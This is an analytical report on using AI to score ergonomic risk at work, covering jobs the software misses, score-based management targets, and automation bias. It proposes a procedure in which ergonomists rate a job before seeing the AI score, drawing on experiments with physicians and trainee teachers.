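In *Including the ergonomist's voice in integrating MSD prevention*, O'Reilly and Van Eerd (2025) interviewed 20 Canadian ergonomists about risk assessment tools. The ergonomists used risk levels and values from the traditional physical methods, and added their general observations of psychosocial and organisational factors. They said that few tools cover both. If a company keeps the scores but stops the ergonomists' visits, it loses those observations, and no one can tell from the scores that they are missing.

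The manifesto *Ergonom+IA* (2025), from the Colombian Association of Ergonomics Researchers, makes a similar complaint about relying exclusively on checklists and questionnaires. It objects mainly that a completed checklist creates a false sense that someone has dealt with the risks. In its example, a checklist records that a worker hunches over when lifting, so the company orders training in lifting technique. A fuller analysis finds that the worker avoids the mechanical lift because fetching it from a cluttered storeroom adds five minutes to a two-minute task, and management encourages speed. The better remedy is to move the lift and review the production incentives, and only then to train people.

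The manifesto offers no data on how often this happens, and the association has a professional interest in deeper analysis. But the example shows how an accurate observation can lead to the wrong remedy. The association recommends combining AI with human knowledge of the work.

### When people without ergonomics training act on the score

Some vendors offer a way to get from a video of a job to a proposed change without an ergonomist. *AI for Workplace Safety* (2025), the American Society of Safety Professionals' announcement of a webinar sponsored by VelocityEHS, describes one such process. Any employee can film a job with a phone and receive its risk level. The AI uses the video and a short description of the task to suggest likely causes of the risk. The employee selects the causes that apply, and the AI proposes changes and predicts their effect.

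These are a vendor's claims. Six months earlier, Occupational Health & Safety's *Workplace Ergonomics* (2025) disputed that AI can predict the effect of a change without a video of the changed job. It also argued that a good assessment should make the client confident that the change will work.

The Colombian example suggests where the process could fail even if the predictions are good. The video would show a worker bending over a heavy object. The software could suggest the real cause only if somebody typed in that the storeroom was far away and that the worker was under pressure to work fast. A supervisor who sets the pace may not think of the pace as a cause.

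A colour code can also hide the instructions that go with a score. If a report shows a medium REBA score in yellow, a manager may conclude that the job can wait until the score turns red, although the REBA worksheet calls for a change soon.

*Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* describes a maker of windmill components where cameras recorded workers throughout the shift and software analysed their postures for risk, using methods such as REBA. The system reported the risks to shift managers, who could discuss them at their daily improvement meetings. This is useful because a shift manager knows the job and can act the same day. But a hazard that the software misses may never come up at the meeting unless a worker or manager raises it.

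Scores can also affect work without anyone reading them. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes scheduling methods designed to finish production quickly while limiting ergonomic exposure, using scores such as RULA and REBA. These methods attach a fixed score to each operation at the design stage, so they don't account for differences between workers or the strain that builds up over a shift. The survey recommends using live scores to trigger changes in the workflow. That would fix this weakness, but it would also let a wrong score take effect immediately. If the software underestimates the strain of a hand-intensive task, the scheduler could give a tired worker more of that work.

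It isn't clear how common these arrangements are. EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026) cites an ASSP report that found 86% of companies exploring or implementing AI in health and safety, but "exploring" includes firms that are only researching it. WSPS's *Improving worker health and safety with AI technology* describes a 2024 survey of about 800 Canadian safety professionals, a quarter of whom reported using AI for health and safety. Neither figure is specific to ergonomic scores.

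### What wider scoring can achieve

Wider scoring can still be an improvement, because many jobs would otherwise get no ergonomist. Beliveau, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Musculoskeletal disorder risk assessment tool use*, surveyed 791 Canadian ergonomics and safety professionals. Of those who used tools to assess the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, 86.4% were certified safety professionals. The University of Waterloo's *Who, what, when, where and why MSD risk assessment tools used* explains that the safety professionals' organisation has more members, so the percentage partly reflects who received the survey. Even so, people outside the ergonomics profession already do much of the scoring.

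Scoring by hand takes time that ergonomists could use for other things. Workplace Material Handling & Safety's *AI-Enhanced Ergonomic Risk Assessments*, a trade article in favour of automation, estimates that an ergonomist who uses a manual scoring tool daily needs 15 to 30 minutes per assessment. At that rate, scoring 200 jobs once would take 50 to 100 hours, not including time to design changes. Demand for these assessments can be large. *User Expertise and Manual Materials Handling Risk Assessment* (2025) surveyed 203 people in Chile who had applied the country's manual handling guide to more than 5,900 job positions, about 29 each on average.

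Software could also make novices' scores more consistent, as the veterinary study by Balogh and colleagues suggests. This would help a company that would otherwise ask several beginners to compare its workstations.

Consistent scoring can make errors harder to notice. If ten beginners score ten similar jobs, their mistakes will vary, and at least one of them may notice a dangerous pinch grip. If the software can't detect pinch grips, it will miss the grip in all ten jobs. Someone reviewing the company's results will then see ten reassuring scores that agree, although they all contain the same error.

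Continuous scoring might capture ordinary work better than an occasional visit does. One ergonomist interviewed by Neumann and colleagues pointed out that people work differently when they know someone is observing them. Workers might stop noticing permanent cameras, or they might feel constant pressure and change how they work, as dos Anjos and colleagues fear.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI risk scoring prevents injuries. Based on a systematic review, the Institute for Work & Health's *Differences in firm-level AI use for health and safety* describes the effectiveness of AI programmes in this field as not yet clear. The strongest argument for wider scoring is therefore that it could direct scarce expert time to the right jobs. Whether it does depends on how many of those jobs the software finds.

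### High-risk jobs that the ergonomist never sees

Screening is normal practice in ergonomics. WorkSafeBC's *Musculoskeletal Injury (MSI) Risk Assessment Worksheet* (2018), from the workplace safety agency of British Columbia, tells users to assess lifting for high risk if they find at least a moderate risk. It also has space for notes on the layout, cold conditions and the rate of work, so users can record concerns that the thresholds don't cover. AI scoring through fixed cameras may not involve anyone who could write such a note.

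In an example with invented numbers, a company has 200 jobs, of which 40 are truly high risk. Its software gives a high score to 80% of the high-risk jobs and 15% of the others.

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk jobs | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Other jobs | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The ergonomist assesses the 56 jobs with high scores and finds 32 that need changing. If they had picked 56 jobs at random, they would have found about 11, so the screening is useful. The gain would be smaller if they had instead chosen jobs using complaints and injury records.

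Eight high-risk jobs remain among the 144 that the ergonomist doesn't assess. The ergonomist has made no mistake, and the company has no easy way to discover the problem. It can count the false warnings from its records, because the ergonomist checked every warning. Every high-risk job the ergonomist confirmed had a high score, because the ergonomist assessed only jobs with high scores. The company could mistake this for perfect detection, however many high-risk jobs the software missed.

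Workers in the eight jobs may complain of pain, which would give the company another chance to identify those jobs. The company will miss that chance if a manager answers the complaint by pointing to the low score.

The company can find some of the missed jobs by asking the ergonomist to review some of the low-scored ones. Suppose that 24 of the low-scored jobs involve hand-intensive work, which the software measures poorly, and that these include six of the eight missed jobs. The table assumes that the ergonomist recognises every high-risk job they review, which is optimistic given how often ergonomists disagree.

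| Low-scored jobs reviewed | Extra assessments | Missed jobs found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A random sample | 20 | 1.1 |
| All hand-intensive jobs | 24 | 6 |
| All low-scored jobs | 144 | 8 |

Reviewing the hand-intensive jobs finds far more of the software's misses than reviewing the random sample, but it works only because the company knows where the software is weak. A random sample can reveal weaknesses that nobody suspected. A sample of 20 jobs has about a 71% chance of including at least one of the eight the software missed, so finding none would be only weak evidence that it had missed nothing.

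The reviews also take time from other work. If the ergonomist has time for only 56 assessments, reviewing ten random low-scored jobs would mean postponing ten high-scored ones. On average, this would find about 0.5 missed high-risk jobs and delay the assessment of nearly six others. The company might reasonably assess the high-scored jobs first, but it should still reserve some time for the sample, because the missed jobs, unlike the delayed ones, aren't on any list for later assessment.

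### When managers set targets in score points

Some large Canadian companies had made ergonomics a management target before AI scoring existed. A few ergonomists interviewed by Neumann and colleagues described score cards that reported ergonomics to senior managers alongside the company's other main measures. One described a 50% improvement target, and an ergonomist said that a poor score often led to questions for the plant manager. The researchers saw this mainly as a benefit, because it involved senior managers and might reduce the need to prove every problem separately.

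Using scores as targets becomes riskier if the target is a reduction in RULA or REBA points, which are only ranks. Points are also easier to remove from some jobs than from others. Lowering four jobs from a REBA score of 6 to 4 takes 8 points off a plant's total, but all four remain at medium risk. Lowering one job from 12 to 4 takes off the same number of points and moves that job from very high to medium risk. If the four small changes are cheaper, a manager with a points target has a reason to choose them, whereas an ergonomist would probably start with the job that scored 12.

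A target can also encourage changes simply because they lower the score. The packer in the earlier example lifts 12 kg boxes and has a REBA score of 9. If the company packs the same goods in 6 kg boxes, the load adds 1 point instead of 2 and the final score falls to 8. Each lift is easier, but the packer has to make twice as many, and REBA doesn't count the lifts in a shift. The change may still be good. An ergonomist could check with the lifting equation, which takes frequency into account, but a manager who only needs a lower REBA score has no reason to ask for that check.

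AI scoring makes targets for risk scores more practical, because a company can update the scores for every job without paying for new assessments. It also adds ways to lower a score without changing the work, such as filming from a different angle or choosing a worker whose height suits the bench. These choices need not be dishonest, since a team that films a job three times and keeps the video that "came out best" may not realise that it has selected the lowest score.

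The Canadian interviews don't describe anyone doing this, so it is a risk to watch for, not an established pattern. Some of the ergonomists presented scores to managers as an order of priority instead of a verdict of safe or unsafe, which is safer and also made the discussions less tense.

### From investigating work to approving results

A company can keep an ergonomist in the process and still give them little to investigate. Suppose supervisors film the jobs, the software scores them and the ergonomist receives 40 reports a week to approve. The ergonomist may correct several joint angles and reject a badly filmed video. But they can't ask the worker when the job hurts or see that the mechanical lift is in a distant storeroom. Their signature then means the report looks plausible, but managers may assume an expert has assessed the job.

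A survey of 514 US workers in September 2026 offers some evidence of a similar misunderstanding about AI-written safety documents, but TRADESAFE, which ran it, sells workplace safety equipment. In the survey, 74% of company leaders said someone independently reviews such documents before use, compared with 23% of safety professionals (Tilo, 2026, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*). TRADESAFE's vice president told EHS Today that leaders may presume someone has checked a document when the people closest to the task know that nobody has (*Is AI Causing Safety Errors?*, 2026).

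The 23% is the share of safety professionals who reported a review, not the share of documents that received one. Some respondents may not have known whether a review took place, and others may review the documents themselves without counting that as an independent review. The survey was about written procedures and hazard assessments, not ergonomic scores.

SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?* describes a similar failure in drug manufacturing. The US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used AI to write specifications and procedures and had not properly reviewed them.

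dos Anjos and colleagues argue that AI could move the whole profession towards approving results. They start from the difference between a task as the company prescribes it and the work that people actually do. Workers constantly adjust to unexpected conditions, and an ergonomist has to interpret those adjustments. AI represents the work through things it can measure, so it leaves some of this out. Its output nevertheless looks objective, and its workings are hard to inspect. Authority may therefore shift from the ergonomist to the output, and the ergonomist changes from an interpreter of work into a validator of metrics. The paper concludes that AI should support ergonomic reasoning within explicit limits.

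Because the argument is conceptual, each step needs separate assessment.

The step about measurement is sound, because any score leaves something out. But it applies equally to a RULA form filled in by hand, so it is an argument against relying on scores in general. The paper also calls the limits of AI structural rather than temporary. That may be true of the need to simplify, but a vendor can close a particular gap by adding a force sensor or a question for the worker. In practice, the remaining gaps matter if they are large enough to change what a company does about a job.

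The evidence that authority shifts to the output is mixed so far. In a VelocityEHS survey of 1,008 safety professionals, reported in The Safety Mag's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*, 70% said they trusted AI-generated insights to inform their safety decisions. That figure comes from a vendor and doesn't mean that they would follow an AI score against their own judgement. The ten ergonomics professionals who tried a commercial scoring product doubted its reliability. But if managers trust the score and control the budget, a sceptical ergonomist may be unable to stop the shift.

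It is uncertain whether automation will shrink the ergonomist's role, because it could expand it instead. Three ergonomists completed a questionnaire about *ErgoReport*, an automated posture report, and agreed that it would make them more productive. An ergonomist who saves 20 minutes on a worksheet could spend that time talking to workers. The employer could instead have the ergonomist approve twice as many reports, and the ergonomist might then lose some scoring skill through lack of practice.

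Researchers could find out which happens by following ergonomists before and after their employers adopt AI scoring. They could record how many hours the ergonomists spend at workstations, how many workers they interview and how often they recommend changes to address hazards the score leaves out. A fall in all three would support the argument by dos Anjos and colleagues, even if the ergonomists corrected every wrong score that reached them.

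## Arranging the assessment so that the expert judges independently

An ergonomist who receives finished reports to approve starts from the software's answer. An employer can avoid this with a judge-first procedure, in which the ergonomist assesses the job before opening the AI score. This gives the ergonomist a rating of their own to compare with the software's, and it leaves a record of what they thought before the software could influence them.

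No published study appears to have tested such a procedure on ergonomists. The one below combines ordinary ergonomic practice with findings from medicine, teacher training and online experiments, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

### The judge-first procedure

1. Watch several cycles of the job and talk to the worker. Film the job if the software needs a video, but don't run the analysis yet.
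2. Measure what a camera measures badly or not at all: the weight of the load, the force of a push or pull, and how far the hands are from the ankles.
3. Fill in the worksheet one body part at a time, and record the total with a sentence or two of reasons. Save this rating so that nobody can change it later.
4. Open the AI score.
5. Compare the two ratings line by line, including load, grip and activity, and look at the frame the software chose.
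6. Where the lines differ, measure again or film from another side. Don't average the two scores.
7. Record both ratings, the final rating, and the observation or measurement that settled it.

Saving the rating in step 3 matters because an ergonomist who has seen the AI score may misremember what they thought before.

Step 4 is harder to delay when fixed cameras score every job continuously. The ergonomist may know that the software flagged a job, because that is why the manager sent them. The manager can partly solve this by giving the ergonomist a list that mixes high- and low-scored jobs, with the scores removed. The low-scored jobs also serve as the sample a company needs to find hazards the software missed.

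If the tool includes a language model that accepts text, the model must also judge independently of the expert. Everett and colleagues, whose trial appears below, told an AI system to analyse each medical case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it took those answers into account anyway. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, only as a hypothesis, recording the clinician's and the model's preliminary judgements separately before either has access to the other's. For an ergonomist, this means leaving estimates such as "I think this is about an 8" out of the job description entered into the tool.

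Steps 5 and 6 resemble the advice on automated ultrasound measurements in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. The paper tells sonographers to treat each value as preliminary, check that the software placed its markers on the right anatomy at the right moment, and measure by hand if they doubt the placement.

### A worked example: the load left at zero

Suppose a stockroom worker lifts a 12 kg crate with good handles onto a high shelf. At the worst moment the worker's head is tipped back (2 points), the trunk is slightly bent (2) and both feet are planted (1), which gives 3 in REBA's Table A. The upper arms are above shoulder height (4), the elbows are nearly straight (2) and the wrists are bent (2), which gives 6 in Table B. The lift is a quick, large change of posture, so the activity score is 1.

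The software gets every one of these postures right, but nobody has entered the weight of the crate. The ergonomist weighs the crate, but they were watching as it left the worker's chest and wrongly scored the upper arms 3 instead of 4.

| Step | Software | Ergonomist's first rating | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A: neck, trunk, legs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Load over 10 kg | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Table B: upper arm, lower arm, wrist | 6 | 5 | 6 |
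| Grip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table C | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Activity | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| REBA score | 6 (medium risk) | 7 (medium risk) | 8 (high risk) |

Entering the load in the software raises the score for the first half of the form from 3 to 5, the Table C score from 5 to 7, and the total from 6 to 8. The higher total changes the instruction on the *REBA Employee Assessment Worksheet* from investigating further to making a change.

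An ergonomist who compared only the totals would probably be satisfied, because 6 and 7 are close and both fall in the medium action level, as does their average of 6.5. But both scores are too low, for unrelated reasons that a line-by-line comparison reveals. On seeing the difference in load, the ergonomist goes back to the scale. For the difference in the upper arm, they check the software's frame, which shows the crate clearing the edge of the shelf, and can confirm the posture by measuring the shelf's height against the worker's shoulder.

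### Evidence for judging before seeing the advice

Deciding first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt quick acceptance of an answer. Others make people wait for the advice or ask them why it might be wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an influential early experiment, found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition". But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing functions also made people less likely to follow correct advice.

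*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether people should judge before or after seeing AI advice. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to judge classroom scenarios before seeing an AI recommendation, after seeing it, or without AI. For each scenario, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons, and an answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading.

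| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who judged before seeing misleading AI advice did about as well as those who had no AI. Those who saw the advice at the start did worse than the group without AI.

The small loss with good advice was not statistically significant, but it matters for deciding when to use the procedure. By these percentages, judging first improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. Yan's statistical model, which adjusts for how well each person did beforehand, implies a larger loss with good advice, of very roughly 4 points, which would put the break-even error rate nearer 20%. The experiment was too small to show which figure is closer to the truth. For ergonomists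 the break-even point may be lower than either, because missing a hazard is usually the more serious error.

A trial with qualified doctors was less favourable to judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians work through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered first, then received the AI's assessment with a commentary on where the two differed. The AI-first group averaged 85%, while the judge-first group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference between the groups' final averages was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was significant.

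These two experiments are compatible because the AI advice differed in quality. The AI in the physicians' trial scored close to 90% on its own and had no planted errors, so its advice was more likely to help than to mislead. Half of the recommendations given to the trainees were deliberately wrong. An AI score for a trunk filmed clearly from the side may be more like the physicians' AI, while a score for a hidden wrist, or one with no load entered, is more like the misleading recommendations. Judging first therefore probably helps most on the parts of the worksheet where the software is weak.

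Some evidence suggests that judging first may not help at all. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people assessing the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists who consulted an AI after forming their own view ended up agreeing with it more than six physicians who used it throughout, and the six were no less accurate. The groups were small and only the group of six included residents, so the result could easily be due to who was in each group. Still, it is a warning that people can form their own judgement and then abandon it as soon as they see the AI's answer.

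*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies found that considering AI output alongside one's own assessment worked better than a sequential hand-off. This looks like stronger counter-evidence, but it isn't clear which of the two categories a judge-first procedure belongs to, because it also ends with the two assessments side by side.

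*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants recorded a decision before seeing the advice, mainly so that researchers could see who changed their mind. An employer who saves the ergonomist's first ratings can likewise see how often the ergonomist moves towards the software's score, even if judging first does not improve accuracy. The review lists cognitive forcing among the interventions that helped, but 20 of its 22 experiments used lay people or other novices.

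### The software as a second reader

When the ergonomist rates first, the software is a second reader, useful mainly for catching what the ergonomist missed. Two recent studies show how professionals respond to a second reader.

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye checked 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. They then saw each image again with the AI software's markings and decided whether to order a CT scan. When the collapse was small and hard to see, physicians first answered "no" 339 times, but they ordered a scan 211 of those times (62%) after seeing the markings.

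In the other 128, they still didn't order a scan, although the software was right. It was right about every image in the study because Cırıl and colleagues left out any it had misread, so the results can't show what a wrong second reading would have done. The survey questions were also confusing, and 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other.

The other study included wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

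This is a good exchange overall, but when the physicians had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 64% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer only 65% of the time, so judging first still left them open to about a third of the wrong advice that contradicted them.

The ergonomist should always open the AI score in the end, not only when they feel unsure, because people don't know which of their confident answers are wrong. The ergonomist in the shelf example, for instance, had no reason to doubt the upper-arm score. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 online participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When participants had to ask for the advice, they did so in only 27% of trials.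 Compared with when the advice was always on screen, they did significantly worse on the pairs the AI had judged correctly, and their small gain on the pairs it had judged wrongly was not significant by itself. Overall accuracy was about the same.

### Explanations and overlays

Most scoring tools already show some explanation, such as a coloured skeleton over the video. The evidence is disappointing on whether seeing how a score arose helps people notice when it is wrong.

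*AI Watchdog* summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove this effect. Liu and colleagues add that explanations can occasionally increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

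Chanda and colleagues' results suggest why. The physicians rated whether each source the AI cited supported its answer, and what they did next differed greatly with these ratings.

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 77% | 34% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 35% | 92% |

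The explanation helped physicians accept good advice but made them much worse at resisting bad advice. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The ratings also came from the physicians themselves, so a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the differences are large, and the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

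A well-fitted skeleton could have the same effect in ergonomics. It is good evidence that the software has found the joints, but it doesn't show whether the load is correct. In the shelf example, an ergonomist who inspected the overlay carefully would find nothing wrong and might trust the score of 6 more. A plain list of what the software measured, what a person entered and what nobody entered would probably be more useful for anything beyond the large, visible angles, though no one seems to have tested such a list.

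### Confidence displays

A tool could also display the uncertainty in each estimated joint position. Raees and Papangelis include displays of AI uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, again mostly in studies with lay participants.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar about a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed most of them, but seeing its output didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. Assistance worked best when the AI was confident and the radiologist was unsure. Uncertain AI output made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed showing the AI's output only to clinicians who are unsure.

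That proposal would not have helped in the shelf example, where the ergonomist was confident but wrong. The finding about uncertain output is more relevant. A guess about a half-hidden wrist may be worse than no wrist score, even if the screen labels the guess as uncertain.

A confidence figure also covers only what the software estimates. The software could report 98% confidence for every joint on the worker at the shelf and still give the wrong action level. A percentage next to the total score is therefore more likely to mislead than one next to each body part.

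### Withholding a score when joints are hidden

The software could leave out uncertain estimates. The best test of this idea, which involved clinicians, found that people don't treat a missing estimate as neutral.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Acute respiratory failure has three common causes, each treated differently, and the AI rated the likelihood of each cause separately. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while for others the AI withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld, and comparable decisions made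 without AI.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had to confirm, before they could continue, that a withheld prediction meant the AI was giving no opinion. They still seem to have read the blank as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or to have thought less about that condition because the other conditions were on screen.

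Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to make the system withhold every wrong prediction. A real product couldn't do this, because there would be no known answers to check its estimates against.

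The ergonomic equivalent is a report that scores the trunk and arms but leaves the wrist blank. If ergonomists react as the clinicians did, some will treat the wrist as safe. Software that converts the blank to the lowest wrist score would produce the same error.

A safer design would not calculate a single total until somebody enters the missing value. In the meantime, it could show the range of possible totals. In the shelf example, with the load entered, a wrist score of 1, 2 or 3 gives a total of 7, 8 or 9. The job could therefore be medium or high risk depending on the position of the hidden wrist, so a second video is worth getting. If every possible wrist score led to the same action level, the ergonomist could leave the score blank. No one appears to have tested this design.

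Withholding some scores may also affect how people use the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave online participants a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on all of them or only some. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice they received when the AI advised on only some decisions, while other participants tended to accept less. Self-rated experts who received advice every time gradually accepted less of it, apparently because weighing each recommendation against their own view was tiring. All of the advice was good, so the study doesn't show whether experts would catch an error. It also measured how expert people felt, not their professional skill.

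### Asking for a reason

It is fairer to ask ergonomists for a one-sentence justification whether they accept or override the AI risk score than to ask only when they override it. If agreement needs only a click, having to justify an override discourages corrections, as extra work did in the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people over-relied on AI less when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. No study seems to have tested requiring ergonomists or similar professionals to give a reason for agreeing with the AI, so that part of the rule remains a proposal.

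When experts give their reasons probably matters more than whether they give them. Every trainee in Yan's experiment had to choose a reason as well as a plan. Those who saw the AI's advice first still copied both parts of the misleading advice almost half the time, because the AI supplied the reason too. An ergonomist who writes a justification after reading the report can likewise restate the report's explanation. The ergonomist therefore records reasons in step 3, before the score appears.

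The final reason should name an observation or a measurement. The next person who opens the file can use "Crate weighed at 12 kg, load field was empty" but not "agree with AI assessment". If the same sentence turns up in 40 reports, the requirement has become a formality and the manager might as well drop it.

### What the procedure costs

Judging first added little time in the physicians' trial. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Six of the 43 judge-first physicians didn't always follow the instructions, for example by giving the AI the case without their own answers. Without their cases, the difference rose to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was significant. Ergonomists on a busy site are likely to skip steps too, since some physicians did so in a supervised one-hour session.

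The added time is likely to be greater in ergonomics, because the expert's first rating requires filling in a worksheet that the software would otherwise complete. A manual assessment takes 15 to 30 minutes by the trade estimate, so the procedure loses most of the time that the software saves on scoring. An employer who bought the software to save that time may object.

Users may also object. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often found the interventions that reduced over-reliance most to be frustrating or cumbersome. A tired ergonomist could enter a careless first rating just to unlock the score, and the record would then wrongly suggest an independent judgment.

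Another drawback is that people reject good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with AI help and 37.2% without it. The AI rarely led them to abandon a correct answer. But GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so the clinicians missed much of the possible benefit.

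Committing to a rating first could make this worse, because people can anchor on their own number as well as on the software's. An ergonomist who has written down a 7 and given reasons for it may be reluctant to change it. The procedure tries to limit this by settling each difference with a measurement instead of an argument about the total. Comparing the scores for each body part before the totals should also help, because conceding one point on the upper arm is easier than conceding that the whole assessment was wrong. Both remedies are plausible but untested.

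Despite these drawbacks, judging independently first may help ergonomists keep workers' trust. In the second experiment of *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a medical consultation were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not if the doctor had first made an independent assessment. Workers might feel the same about an ergonomist who watches them work before opening the report.

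### When a lighter procedure is enough

The full procedure is worth the effort when a wrong score would have serious consequences and be hard to notice. The clearest case is a low score that would end the review of a job, especially if a worker has complained of pain. The procedure is also worth using for hand-intensive jobs, because the software is least accurate at the wrist, and for jobs with heavy loads or scores near the boundary between two action levels. A company should also use it for the first assessments with a new product or camera position, and when the score will decide between costly redesigns.

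A lighter version is reasonable when the score is only used to choose which job to visit first, or when the company is going to change the job anyway. It also suits postures that the software has tested well on, such as a trunk seen clearly from the side. Starting from the software's output isn't always harmful. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), radiologists read chest X-rays more accurately and quickly when AI had prefilled their reports, and novices gained the most. These are averages, so they don't show what happened when the AI's entries were wrong.

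In the lighter version, the ergonomist writes down an expected action level and the points for load, grip and activity before opening the score. They then look at the frame the software chose and check that the software's load, grip and activity points match their own. The table lists which parts of the full procedure to keep and who has tested each one.

| Measure | Tested on | Result so far | In the lighter version |
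|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the score | Physicians, trainee teachers, lay people | Less harm from wrong advice; possible loss when the AI is better than the person | Action level, load, grip and activity only |
| Software as second reader | Physicians | Recovers many missed findings; some harmful changes | Keep |
| Explanations and overlays | Physicians, lay people | Can make wrong advice more convincing | Look at the chosen frame |
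| Confidence displays | Mostly lay people | No clear benefit | Leave out |
| Withholding doubtful estimates | Clinicians, lay people | Fewer unneeded actions, but more missed problems than without AI | Keep, but show no single total |
| Reason for agreeing as well as overriding | Nobody; only proposed | Unknown | One line |
| Settling differences by measuring | Nobody; only proposed | Unknown | Measure load and reach |

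The lighter procedure can save a lot of time. If the full procedure adds 30 minutes to an assessment and the lighter one adds 5, then assessing the 56 high-scored jobs in the earlier screening example would take 28 extra hours with the full procedure and less than 5 extra hours with the lighter one.

The ergonomist should switch to the full procedure if the two action levels differ, if the software had a poor view of a body part that the job depends on, or if a worker reports pain that the score doesn't explain. In the shelf example, the lighter version would have been enough, because the missing load was the software's only mistake and the ergonomist would have seen the zero. If the software had also scored the upper arm too low, the total would have been 7 even with the load entered, and the ergonomist would have accepted that score because they expected medium risk.

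## Training assessors and testing whether they catch wrong scores

Even with a judge-first procedure, some ergonomists will give up their own correct rating when the software disagrees. Training might make this less likely, but the evidence is thin and comes mostly from students and physicians, so an employer who trains ergonomists also needs to test whether the training worked.

### Warnings and instruction

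The simplest training, a warning that the software can be wrong, seems to do little on its own. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", although training could still reduce it.

Longer courses haven't solved the problem either. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour AI course, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped them somewhat.

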